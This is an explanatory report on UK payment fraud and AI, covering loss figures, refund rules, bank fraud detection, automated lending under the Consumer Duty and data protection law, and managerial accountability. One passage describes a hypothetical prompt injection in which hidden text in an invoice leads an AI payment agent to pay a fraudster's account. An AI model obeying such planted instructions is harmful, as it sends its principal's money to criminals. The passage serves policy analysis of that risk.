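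| Losses | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payment fraud | £1,228.2m | £1,279.8m | £659.5m |
| Unauthorised fraud | £744.2m | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| APP fraud | £484.0m | £576.4m | £316.0m |
| APP: investment | – | £221.5m | £126.3m |
| APP: purchase | – | £118.1m | £66.0m |
| APP: advance fee | – | £58.4m | £34.0m |
| APP: impersonating bank or police | – | £55.5m | – |
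| APP: invoice and mandate | – | £41.3m | – |
| APP: romance | – | £39.2m | – |
| APP: other impersonation | – | £36.9m | – |
| APP: impersonating a chief executive | – | £5.6m | – |

APP losses rose 19% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 they were 22% higher than a year earlier. Losses to investment, purchase and romance scams all reached record levels in 2025, as did losses to advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays upfront for something that never arrives. Losses to scams in which criminals impersonate banks or the police were the lowest since 2020.

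This pattern gives mixed evidence about AI's role in fraud. Fake celebrity videos could help explain the growth in investment scams, but losses from impersonation scams fell, even though voice cloning is well suited to them. Banks may have become better at stopping impersonation scams, for example by checking that the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer typed. That check does little against an investment scam, because the victim means to pay the account named.

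Cifas members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, and 72% of them involved identity fraud or account takeover, according to FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime*. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports over 220,000 cases for January to June 2026. That was a record for the first half of a year, but it is about half the 2025 total, so growth has probably been modest.

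Police figures for some scams are much higher than the banks'. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts reported investment fraud losses for the year at £879.8m, four times UK Finance's total. For romance fraud, FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year, finds City of London Police* gives a police figure more than two and a half times UK Finance's. People can report losses to the police that did not involve a UK bank transfer, or that their bank did not confirm as fraud.

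### How much of this fraud is due to AI

None of these totals shows how much fraud is due to AI. UK Finance sorts APP fraud into eight types according to the story the criminal tells, and a fake investment counts as investment fraud whether a person or a model wrote the advertisement. Many of the 2025 cases will also have begun earlier, because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened.

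APP scams that begin online don't necessarily involve AI. Purchase scams made up about 69% of APP cases in the first half of 2026, and a person can advertise a non-existent sofa on a marketplace without using AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* overlooks this when it treats the fact that two-thirds of APP cases began online as a reflection of scammers' use of AI.

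The police count reports in which the victim named AI as a factor. These rose by 395%, from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 in the following year, and the losses in them rose from £1.2m to £9.6m. The £9.6m is equivalent to about 1% of what victims reported losing to investment fraud alone in 2025.

The true share could be much higher, because victims fooled by a cloned voice may still think it was real. The growth rate, however, could be overstated, because people who have read about deepfakes are more likely to suspect one. The police also replaced their reporting service in December 2025, and a change in how it collects information could have affected the count.

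In a similar count by the FBI, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632m of the $8.6bn that Americans reported losing to investment scams in 2025, or about 7%. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* takes this to suggest that most victims cannot recognise AI's role. That may be right, but the share would also be low if most of the scams had not used AI.

Better data would start with a random sample of confirmed frauds. Investigators would examine the advertisements, recordings and messages, instead of relying on what the victim noticed, and could compare them with material on devices seized from criminals. This would show how often criminals use AI, but not how much money they would have stolen without it. For that, researchers would also need to know how often similar approaches succeed with and without AI. If AI multiplies the success rate by a factor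 *k*, then

share of losses due to AI = share of losses involving AI × (1 − 1/*k*)

If AI plays a part in 60% of losses and makes an approach one and a half times as likely to succeed, a third of those losses, or 20% of the total, are due to AI. This estimate leaves out scams that criminals attempt only because AI has made them cheap to run. To include them, the researchers would also need to count failed attempts.

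BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in its foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose 62% in 2025. Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose far less. This could be because AI made scams cheaper to attempt, or because banks became better at spotting them.

### Who bears the loss

If a criminal takes money without the customer's authorisation, the bank must normally refund it promptly under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Reimbursement for authorised push payment (APP) fraud became mandatory on 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the two main systems for sending money between UK banks, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so a bank that lets fraudsters open accounts now bears part of the losses.

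| What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A criminal gets into an account and takes £20,000 | The customer's bank |
| The customer is tricked into sending £20,000 to another UK bank | Each bank pays £10,000 |
| The same, but for £100,000 | Each bank pays £42,500 and the customer loses £15,000 |
| The fraudster's account is at the customer's own bank | The customer, unless the bank chooses to pay |
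| The customer sends the money abroad | The customer, unless the bank chooses to pay |
| The customer buys cryptocurrency and sends that to the fraudster | Usually the customer |

The rules also let the sending firm deduct an excess of up to £100 and give victims 13 months from the last payment to claim. A firm can refuse to reimburse someone who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning without good reason. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Disputes with a genuine trader over poor work or late delivery don't count as fraud. A customer who disagrees with the firm's decision can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

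The rules are the same whether or not the fraudster used AI, but a convincing deepfake should make it harder for a bank to argue that the customer was grossly negligent.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms repaid 88% of the money lost through payments covered by the rules in the 18 months to March 2026. They closed 82% of claims for these payments within five business days and rejected only 3% on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. But only 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 claims that consumers made were covered by the rules.

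UK Finance's figures, which also cover international payments and larger companies, show a lower reimbursement rate. Banks returned 61% of the money lost to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025 (City AM wrongly describes this as 61% of victims) and 65% in the first half of 2026.

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), an independent evaluation found that the policy had brought a net benefit in its first year. A £73m fall in fraud seems hard to reconcile with the 19% rise in APP losses, but fraudsters may have moved to payments the rules don't cover. The consumer group Which? pointed to particularly sharp rises in transfers within the same bank and to other countries. If that is the explanation, extending the rules to same-bank transfers would be fairly simple, since one bank holds both accounts. International payments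 are harder because the UK cannot make a foreign bank pay half.

The banks want technology and telecoms companies to contribute. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP cases started on online platforms and 16% on telecoms networks, with each linked to a third of the losses. UK Finance is lobbying for its members, but its point about incentives is reasonable. A platform that earns money from a fraudulent advertisement has less reason to look for it if somebody else refunds the victim.

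### When the fraudster tricks an AI agent

Both sets of refund rules assume that a person decides to pay. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use different bank details, and the agent does so.

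The bank could say that the business authorised the payment when it gave the agent permission to settle invoices. The business could reply that it had agreed to pay its suppliers, not a fraudster who misled the software. If the payment was authorised, the APP rules might still not help, because they refer to a fraudster who deceives a consumer, and nobody deceived the owner. The business might therefore be covered by neither the APP rules nor the rules on unauthorised payments. A bank could reduce the risk by letting the agent pay only recipients the owner had already approved.

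Few people let AI agents pay for things yet, but AI can already lead shoppers to fraudsters. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website closed in 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was including copycat sites in its shopping answers. If a shopper then pays one of these sites by bank transfer, the ordinary rules on authorised push payment (APP) fraud can apply, because the fraudster deceived the shopper rather than an AI agent.

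### How banks use AI to find fraud

A bank's system compares each payment with the data it holds on the customer. A first payment of £4,000 to a new account at 2am is unusual for someone who normally pays only rent and bills. The system may also check how the customer is using the app and whether other banks have reported the receiving account. It combines these signals into a score, and the bank sets the score threshold for a warning, a phone call or a block.

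Banks can spot fraud better when they have more of a customer's transaction history. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Soups Ranjan, whose company sells transaction-monitoring software, said that people tend to have their main account at a large bank and a second account at a newer one. The newer bank therefore doesn't see their salary come in or know whom they usually pay.

Fraud is also rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. TRAIS (2025), a research project on responsible AI, suggested to the committee that generative AI could create synthetic examples to make up for this. It also warned that fraud detection needs continual updates, which add cost. Criminals change their methods when a bank blocks them, so a model can miss scams that emerged after it was trained.

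Investment scams are especially hard to catch. They often start with small payments that look ordinary, and by the time the sums grow, the recipient is already familiar. A victim who trusts the investment may also click through every warning.

Banks prevented £1.68bn of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. UK Finance does not say how much of this was due to AI, and the figure does not account for the legitimate payments that banks also blocked.

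### Why most fraud alerts are wrong

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and flags 0.5% of the genuine payments. It stops 90 frauds and about 5,000 genuine payments (0.5% of 999,900). Of the roughly 5,090 alerts, 90 are for actual frauds, which is under 2%.

The system wrongly flags only a small share of honest payments, but there are 9,999 honest payments for every fraudulent one, so it still produces many false alerts. Fraud scores on insurance claims have a milder form of this problem, because fraudulent claims are much more common than fraudulent payments. The bank can reduce false alerts by raising the score needed to trigger one, but then it misses more fraud, as this table of invented settings shows.

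| Setting | Frauds stopped | Honest payments stopped | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Middle | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Relaxed | 40 | 100 | 28.6% |

The best setting depends on how much a false alarm costs. The average APP case in 2025 involved about £2,320, so stopping 90 of them would save roughly £209,000, or about £42 for each of the 5,000 false alarms. By this measure, the cautious setting is worthwhile if the average false alarm costs the customer and the bank less than £42 between them. The middle setting may still be better, since moving from there to the cautious one stops only 20 more frauds, worth about £46,000, and adds 4,000 false alarms. That saves less than £12 per additional false alarm.

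These calculations leave out the distress of being defrauded, which is a reason to accept more false alarms. They also assume that an alert stops the fraud, which it won't if the victim has been coached to tell the bank that everything is fine.

A two-minute phone call costs an innocent customer far less than £42, but a blocked payment can cost far more, for example if it makes them miss the completion date on a house or leaves them unable to pay for a hotel abroad at night. Since October 2024, banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days while they investigate. They must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay, but that won't compensate a buyer who has lost the house to someone else.

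A frozen account is worse because the customer can't use any of the money in it. Wages may still arrive, but rent and loan payments fail, and the missed payments can damage the customer's credit record. If the bank suspects money laundering, the law against tipping off suspects may prevent it from explaining the freeze. If a bank wrongly records someone as a fraudster in the Cifas database, other banks may also refuse them an account, for up to six years if nobody corrects the entry.

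Banks can avoid much of this harm by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. In the example, the bank could ask all 5,090 customers a specific question, such as whether anyone had told them to keep the payment secret, and hold only the payments where the answer was worrying. It could also leave customers enough access to buy food and pay rent while it investigates. The refund rules give banks a strong reason to stop fraud, because banks pay for much of the fraud they miss. They have less reason to avoid false alarms, because most of the harm usually falls on the innocent customer.

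## How firms must apply the Consumer Duty and data protection law to AI

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the FCA does not intend to write rules specifically for AI. A lender therefore has to make its own decisions about how to meet broad duties, such as what to put in a refusal email and how many refusals its staff should check.

Suppose a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan to replace her boiler. A model puts her risk of default at 12%, above the lender's limit of 8%, and the website rejects her application within seconds, without any member of staff seeing it. A missed card payment last year counted most against her, but she says the card company recorded it by mistake. Apart from the Equality Act, the lender's main duties towards her come from the Consumer Duty and data protection law.

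### The structure of the Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty's overarching principle is that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under this principle, three "cross-cutting" rules apply to everything a firm does for these customers, and rules on four "outcomes" cover particular parts of the relationship. The Duty protects applicants as well as existing customers, so the lender owes this duty to the woman it refused.

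| Part of the Duty | What the firm must do | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting rule | Act in good faith | Would it be willing to tell applicants what data it uses? |
| Cross-cutting rule | Avoid causing foreseeable harm | How often are the credit records it relies on wrong? |
| Cross-cutting rule | Enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives | Can she find out how to qualify? |
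| Products and services outcome | Design products for a defined group of customers | Does the model refuse many of the people the loan is meant for? |
| Price and value outcome | Charge a price that is reasonable for the benefits | If it offered her a higher rate instead, would the rate be fair? |
| Consumer understanding outcome | Communicate so that customers can make informed decisions | Could she spot the wrong record from the email? |
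| Consumer support outcome | Give support that meets customers' needs | Can she reach someone able to reopen the application? |

The Duty does not entitle her to the loan. If she could not afford the repayments, a refusal would be the better outcome, and the FCA's lending rules separately require the lender to check affordability.

The rule on foreseeable harm is harder to apply. The lender could not have known about this mistake, but it knows that some credit records are wrong and that its model will refuse some people because of them. It needs a way to catch such errors, but the Duty does not specify one. One lender might show every refused applicant the records that counted against them. Another might check a second credit reference agency before refusing anyone close to the approval threshold.

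The FCA judges firms by what it could reasonably expect of a prudent firm in the same business. That standard works well for tasks such as answering the phone, where firms have decades of common practice, but less well for a new kind of AI model, because there may be no settled practice to compare with.

### When a model may decide alone

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main UK data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old text, which had exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and the *Commencement No. 6* regulations (2026) brought the change fully into force on 5 February 2026.

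The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Lenders could often rely on the contract exception before, so the change affects them less than this description suggests. But they no longer have to show that automating the decision was necessary.

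The new articles apply when a decision is made without meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The decision on the boiler loan meets the first condition and almost certainly the second, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is less clear whether cutting someone's card limit from £3,000 to £2,500 is significant enough.

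A lender can now fully automate such decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the required safeguards. Two restrictions remain. One is that a lender cannot fully automate a significant decision if any of the data processing behind it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime. The lender would therefore need a different basis for an automatic fraud check that rejects applicants.

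The other restriction covers sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or trade union membership. A firm can use this data in a fully automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or if a narrow condition involving a substantial public interest applies.

When a lender uses bank transactions to assess an applicant, her statements might show union subscriptions, donations to a mosque and payments to a clinic. The lender has to judge whether its model is using sensitive data if it only adds these payments to her monthly spending. A cautious lender could remove them first, at the risk of overestimating what she can afford. Another might ask for her explicit consent, and send the application to a member of staff if she declined.

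Lenders that buy a score from another company must also work out who made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. UK courts can take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

### What to tell the applicant

Under the 2025 Act, the lender must have measures in place to give the applicant information about the decision, but the Act does not specify how much. The ICO's draft guidance in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the information must be about the actual decision, so repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, the period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must also explain how to challenge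 the decision, and the draft says it should do this when it delivers the decision.

A stock phrase such as "information held on your credit file" would therefore probably not be enough. The Consumer Credit Act also requires a lender to name the credit reference agency if it refuses someone credit because of that agency's data.

The lender still has to decide how many factors to mention and how precisely. The draft says firms "should" include the factors that contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the decision. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects firms to do to comply effectively, so leaving out a minor factor would not necessarily break the law. If factors interact in the model, two honest lenders could name different main reasons for the same refusal.

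One lender might send a short email saying that the main reason for refusing credit was a card payment recorded as missed in March, with the credit reference agency's name and a link for requesting a review. Another might list five factors with their weights and add that a lower card balance would have led to approval. Both could reasonably claim to comply with the Consumer Duty and data protection law.

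The short email is probably better for this applicant. In the FCA's randomised trial of credit explanations, participants were good at spotting wrong data, and those who saw more of the algorithm's logic were worse at noticing its other faults. The longer email would be more useful if the missed payment were genuine and she wanted to qualify next year. The Duty requires firms to test important communications where appropriate, so the lender could send each version to some applicants and compare how many report errors.

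### How much human review counts

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the lender is making a decision, from human intervention, which a customer can request afterwards. If an employee is meaningfully involved in refusing an application, the decision is not solely automated, so the applicant does not have the new statutory rights to information, intervention and challenge. This gives lenders an incentive to add a person to the process even if that person contributes little.

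An employee who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Under the draft guidance, token involvement does not count, and Inside Privacy reports that designing the system does not count either. So the managers who chose the 8% limit do not legally count as involved in this refusal. The Act also requires the lender to consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means automatically assessing someone's characteristics, as a credit model does.

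Many arrangements are harder to classify. Suppose staff spend ten minutes on each application and can overrule the model, but follow it 98% of the time. The model may be very good, or staff may be reluctant to disagree with it. A lender could treat these as human decisions, or it could avoid having to classify them by offering the safeguards to every applicant, an approach discussed in Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

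A lender could test how much the model's score influences staff by hiding it from them for a random sample of applications. If staff disagreed with the model in 20% of those cases, but in only 2% of cases where they could see the score, the score would be strongly influencing them. That would be a reason to look more closely at whether their involvement was meaningful, but it wouldn't prove that it was meaningless, because the score contains useful information.

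The draft is clearer about intervention. It requires a person to review the decision, with a real possibility of changing it. The reviewer should have the authority and training to change the decision, see the data the system used, and consider any evidence the applicant sends. Random spot checks don't satisfy the requirement because the customer must be able to start the review.

If the woman sends a letter in which the card company admits its mistake, the reviewer can't just run the model again on the old data. But correcting the record might only reduce her estimated risk from 12% to 9%, which is still over the limit. One lender might let reviewers approve applicants with an estimated risk of up to 10% if other evidence is good. Another might let them correct the data but not approve anyone above 8%, to treat all applicants alike. The second policy is more doubtful under the draft, which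 says reviewers should have discretion but not how much.

### How much monitoring is enough

The Duty requires firms to monitor their customers' outcomes regularly and look for groups that fare worse. The board, or its equivalent, must review the results at least once a year. The rules set no sample size or acceptable error rate. The ICO's draft adds that firms should track how often human reviewers change automated decisions, because frequent changes may mean the system has a problem.

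Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 of them ask for a review, and staff overturn 30 refusals. People are more likely to ask for a review if they have spotted a mistake, so the 15% overturn rate doesn't mean that 1,500 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong.

A random sample gives a better estimate. If staff check 300 refusals and find that 6 relied on wrong data, the error rate in the sample is 2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%, or 100 to 400 people a year.

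The same sample can miss a serious problem in a small group. If only 30 of the 300 applicants were vulnerable customers and none of their refusals contained an error, the true error rate for vulnerable customers could still be almost 10%. To be reasonably confident that this rate was below 1%, the lender would need to find no errors in about 300 refusals from that group. One lender might think 300 refusals in total is proportionate, while another might take extra samples from groups it is worried about.

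These checks find wrong data but don't show whether the lender refused people who would have repaid. The lender could learn that by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whose estimated risk was slightly above 8%. It would have to satisfy itself that each could afford the loan, and some would still default. A more cautious lender might consider those defaults foreseeable harm. The Duty doesn't clearly settle which lender is right.

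### How the applicant gets redress

The applicant's quickest remedy is to ask the lender for a human review. Under the ICO's draft, the lender must respond without undue delay and within a month. It can extend that deadline by two months if the request is complex or she has made several.

She can also complain to the lender under the FCA's rules, which normally give it eight weeks to send a final response, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A separate statutory process for data protection complaints has applied since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The lender must acknowledge such a complaint within 30 days, and she can then take it to the ICO.

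The deadlines are clear, but customers don't usually say which procedure they are using. If a customer writes, "This is wrong, please get someone to look at it", one lender might log the message under all three procedures and work to the shortest deadline. Another might do the human review first and open a complaint only if she is still unhappy. The second approach involves less paperwork, but if the message qualifies as a complaint, the eight-week complaint deadline is already running.

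Her loss is also hard to value. If the mistake led her to borrow £5,000 elsewhere for three years at 24% interest instead of 9%, she would repay about £1,340 more. To recover that, she would probably have to show that this lender would have accepted her with the correct record, which only the lender can easily test. The ombudsman would be more likely to make the lender reconsider her application than to order it to lend, because lenders have considerable freedom to set their own limits.

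She can sue for compensation if a breach of data protection law caused her damage, but she can't sue over a breach of the Consumer Duty. She would also have to get the card company or the credit reference agency to correct the record. Otherwise, another lender could refuse her for the same reason.

### Guidance from the ICO and the FCA

The ICO published detailed draft guidance on these rights on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May (ICO, 2026). Its overview, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says the ICO will withdraw the old guidance once it has finalised the new version. Until then, lenders have only draft guidance on the current law, because the finished guidance covers a law that no longer applies. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026.

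A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due to follow. It would carry more weight than guidance, because courts must take a relevant statutory code into account. On 29 May, the ICO (2026) listed the code and separate guidance on AI agents among its work for 2026/27.

In June 2025, Rathi and John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, announced the code in *Tech, trust and teamwork*. They wrote that "we" would develop it, which made it sound like a joint project with the FCA, but the ICO's overview describes it as the ICO's own. A code on data protection would not necessarily answer questions about the Consumer Duty, such as how much monitoring is enough.

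In a joint statement first issued in March 2026, the FCA and ICO (2026) explained how firms can use information about customers' vulnerability while complying with both the Duty and data protection law. This should help a lender check whether vulnerable applicants get worse outcomes, but the statement does not cover how to explain or review an automated refusal.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanied the draft, suggests that firms need the help. It found uncertainty about when the rules apply and what safeguards they require, and inconsistent practice on human involvement and transparency.

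### The argument between general and specific rules

Several contributors to the Treasury Committee's inquiry complained that firms bear the burden of interpreting general rules. They were three trade bodies (techUK for technology companies, Innovate Finance for financial technology firms, and the Association of British Insurers), the law firm Burges Salmon, and Omar Salem. The trade bodies speak for members who would like more certainty, but the boiler loan example supports their complaint, because a lender could read both sets of rules carefully and still not know how many refusals to check.

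Working out how the rules apply also costs small firms more relative to their size. If legal advice and testing cost £50,000, a lender with 500,000 applications pays 10p per application, while one with 5,000 pays £10. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review raised a similar concern that the fixed costs of AI investment could favour large established firms.

The FCA told the committee that existing rules give it "enough regulatory bite". These rules do let it act against a lender whose model harms customers without first proving that the lender broke a rule about AI. But the complaint is that firms are unsure what the FCA will accept, and strong enforcement powers make that uncertainty more worrying for them.

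A better argument for the FCA's approach is that rules about outcomes stay relevant as technology changes. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* recounts that the regulator was already examining insurers' use of big data in 2016. If it had written detailed rules then, they would probably have focused on pricing models, with little on chatbots or AI agents. The question of whether a refused applicant can understand the decision and get help applies to all three technologies. The FCA argued again for technology-neutral rules in late 2025, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), and HSF Kramer reports that the Mills Review called the current framework a "credible foundation".

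Detailed rules can also encourage firms to do the minimum. If the FCA required lenders to check 300 refusals a year, many would check exactly 300, including some with so many vulnerable applicants that they should check far more.

Evidence on what firms want is mixed. Rathi and Edwards reported that firms at a meeting on 9 May 2025 said very little about particular regulations blocking innovation, and that many, especially smaller ones, wanted clearer examples of "what good looks like". In a 2024 survey they cited, 33% of firms named data protection as a constraint on adopting AI, and 20% named FCA rules. Data protection law is more detailed than FCA rules on automated decisions, so detail alone may not make firms feel less constrained.

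TheCityUK, a financial industry body, reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some of its members wanted non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. After the Mills Review, A&O Shearman wrote in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that it expected the Duty to stay unchanged, with some clarification for autonomous AI. The FCA's October 2026 practice paper then gave examples relating to the Duty. Latham & Watkins's briefing on that paper, republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says firms have welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but struggled to apply existing rules to new situations.

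Ministers can make specific rules without changing the Consumer Duty. The 2025 Act allows them, with Parliament's approval, to define meaningful human involvement for particular kinds of case and to add to the required safeguards. For example, they could require lenders to name the records that led to a refusal, which would settle part of what lenders must tell the applicant.

### What the EU's AI Act would add

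The EU has chosen more specific rules. Its AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* explains. The high-risk category also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). It does not include motor and home insurance, so the Act's high-risk rules would not cover the car insurance prices that Citizens Advice complained about in Britain.

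| Issue | UK law | EU AI Act for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Data protection impact assessment | The supplier assesses conformity with the Act, and the lender assesses the effect on fundamental rights |
| Bias | General duties on discrimination and outcomes | Explicit duty to examine training data for bias |
| Human role | Review on request after a solely automated decision | Oversight designed into the system and assigned to competent people |
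| Explanation | Information about solely automated decisions | Right to an explanation even if a person made the final decision |
| Records | Audit trail recommended in the ICO's draft | Technical documentation, automatic logs and registration in an EU database |

The right to an explanation would make the biggest difference to the woman with the broken boiler. A British lender can avoid the new safeguards by meaningfully involving an employee in the refusal. Under the EU Act, an applicant can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if an employee was involved.

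The EU has postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the delay in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the amending law came into force on 27 July. Systems already on the market by the new date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

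According to the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. Suppliers need those standards because the Act uses general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Until the technical standards are ready, EU lenders will therefore face some of the same guesswork as British ones.

Specific rules also raise a new question about which systems they cover. The EU Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If a lender refused the boiler loan using a scorecard whose points its staff had set by hand, the Act's high-risk rules would probably not apply. The UK's rules on automated decisions would still apply, because they depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved, not on the type of software.

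## Which senior manager answers for harm caused by AI

The Consumer Duty and data protection law place duties mainly on firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can also take action against an individual manager. Parliament legislated for the regime in 2013, after a commission on banking standards recommended a new framework focused on senior management. The regulators applied it to banks from March 2016, and Parliament then required them to extend it to all authorised firms, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*.

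### Finding the responsible manager

A firm needs the regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. No role is specifically for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to focus on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, and notes that the chief risk function normally covers risk controls. But any manager whose area uses an AI tool could be responsible too, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that such a manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleague in charge of IT.

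When a bank uses a model to decide loan applications, the head of lending might answer for which applicants are refused, the chief operations officer for a faulty installation, and the chief risk officer for a failure to check the model independently. A small lender may have no separate approved roles for operations or risk, so the chief executive will often answer for all three.

When John Grady MP asked whether the FCA would create a senior role for AI, David Geale of the FCA said the existing framework would cover it, according to the Treasury Committee's transcript of 15 October 2025. A dedicated role would give the regulator one obvious person to question, but it could also encourage the head of lending to treat an AI model's loan refusals as someone else's responsibility. A firm can get much of the same clarity by naming each important AI system in an existing manager's statement of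 responsibilities.

### What the regulator must prove

To sanction a manager for a breach by the firm, the FCA must show that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the person was a senior manager at the time;
3. the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
4. the person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach occurring or continuing.

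The original plan would have made managers prove that they took reasonable steps. The FCA was consulting on guidance about this "presumption of responsibility" in 2015 when the Treasury decided to change the regime. In the *UK Financial Conduct Authority statement following press reports*, Tracey McDermott, the FCA's acting chief executive, said the presumption "could have been helpful" but "was never a panacea". Parliament removed it in 2016, so the FCA now has to identify what a reasonable manager would have done differently.

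The FCA can also act against a manager who breaks its conduct rules, which include a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure the business is controlled effectively. Its guidance on these rules emphasises "personal culpability", meaning that the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers a hypothetical AI tool that cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. The outcome is the same as before in 95% of cases, but the tool fails badly in the other 5%. The senior manager approved it after a good pilot, knowing it might sometimes behave unexpectedly, and put imperfect safeguards in place. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not culpable, but says the matter is arguable.

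A manager's liability for an AI tool could change over time. If the tool handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 5% wrong, it fails 500 people a month. Approving it may have been reasonable, but a manager must also take reasonable steps to stop a breach continuing. A manager who left the tool running for six months after the failures became clear would have a much weaker defence.

### Cases so far

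There appears to be no published case in which a UK regulator has sanctioned a senior manager over an AI system. Geale told the committee he was not aware of the FCA telling any firm that its management structures for AI were inadequate. He described enforcement action in the high-cost, short-term credit market, where a firm had not adequately understood an algorithm that was producing poor outcomes. He did not name the firm or mention any action against its managers.

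The closest case against an individual involved an ordinary IT system. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer platform, which locked many customers out of their accounts. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could face similar criticism.

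Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to use supervision and enforcement against failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 firms.

### Whether a manager can control a model nobody can explain

The trade body Innovate Finance argued in its written evidence (AIFS0057) that the regime and some AI models are incompatible. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

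1. Managers must show that they understand and control the risks in their area.
2. Nobody can explain how some AI models reach their outputs.
3. Managers therefore cannot meet the test for those models.

Geale replied that "I did not understand it" is no defence. He said managers should understand what they are deploying, "or you should understand what you are seeking to achieve". If it is enough to understand the aim and measure the results, a manager can meet this standard without being able to explain the model. But if managers must understand the model itself, Geale's answer only restates the problem Innovate Finance raised.

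The argument also uses "understand" in two senses. In the first premise it means understanding risks, such as how often a model wrongly refuses people and what happens to them, while in the second it means understanding the model's internal workings. A manager can know that about 1% of a model's refusals are mistakes without being able to say why it refused a particular person. The conclusion follows only if a manager who can't explain a model's outputs also can't control its risks.

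Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee accepted that nobody fully understands these models. He suggested limiting what a model can do, testing it, checking for surprises, comparing it with a simplified version and adding a kill switch. UK Finance told the committee that firms already control algorithmic trading in a similar way, with checks before each trade and monitoring afterwards.

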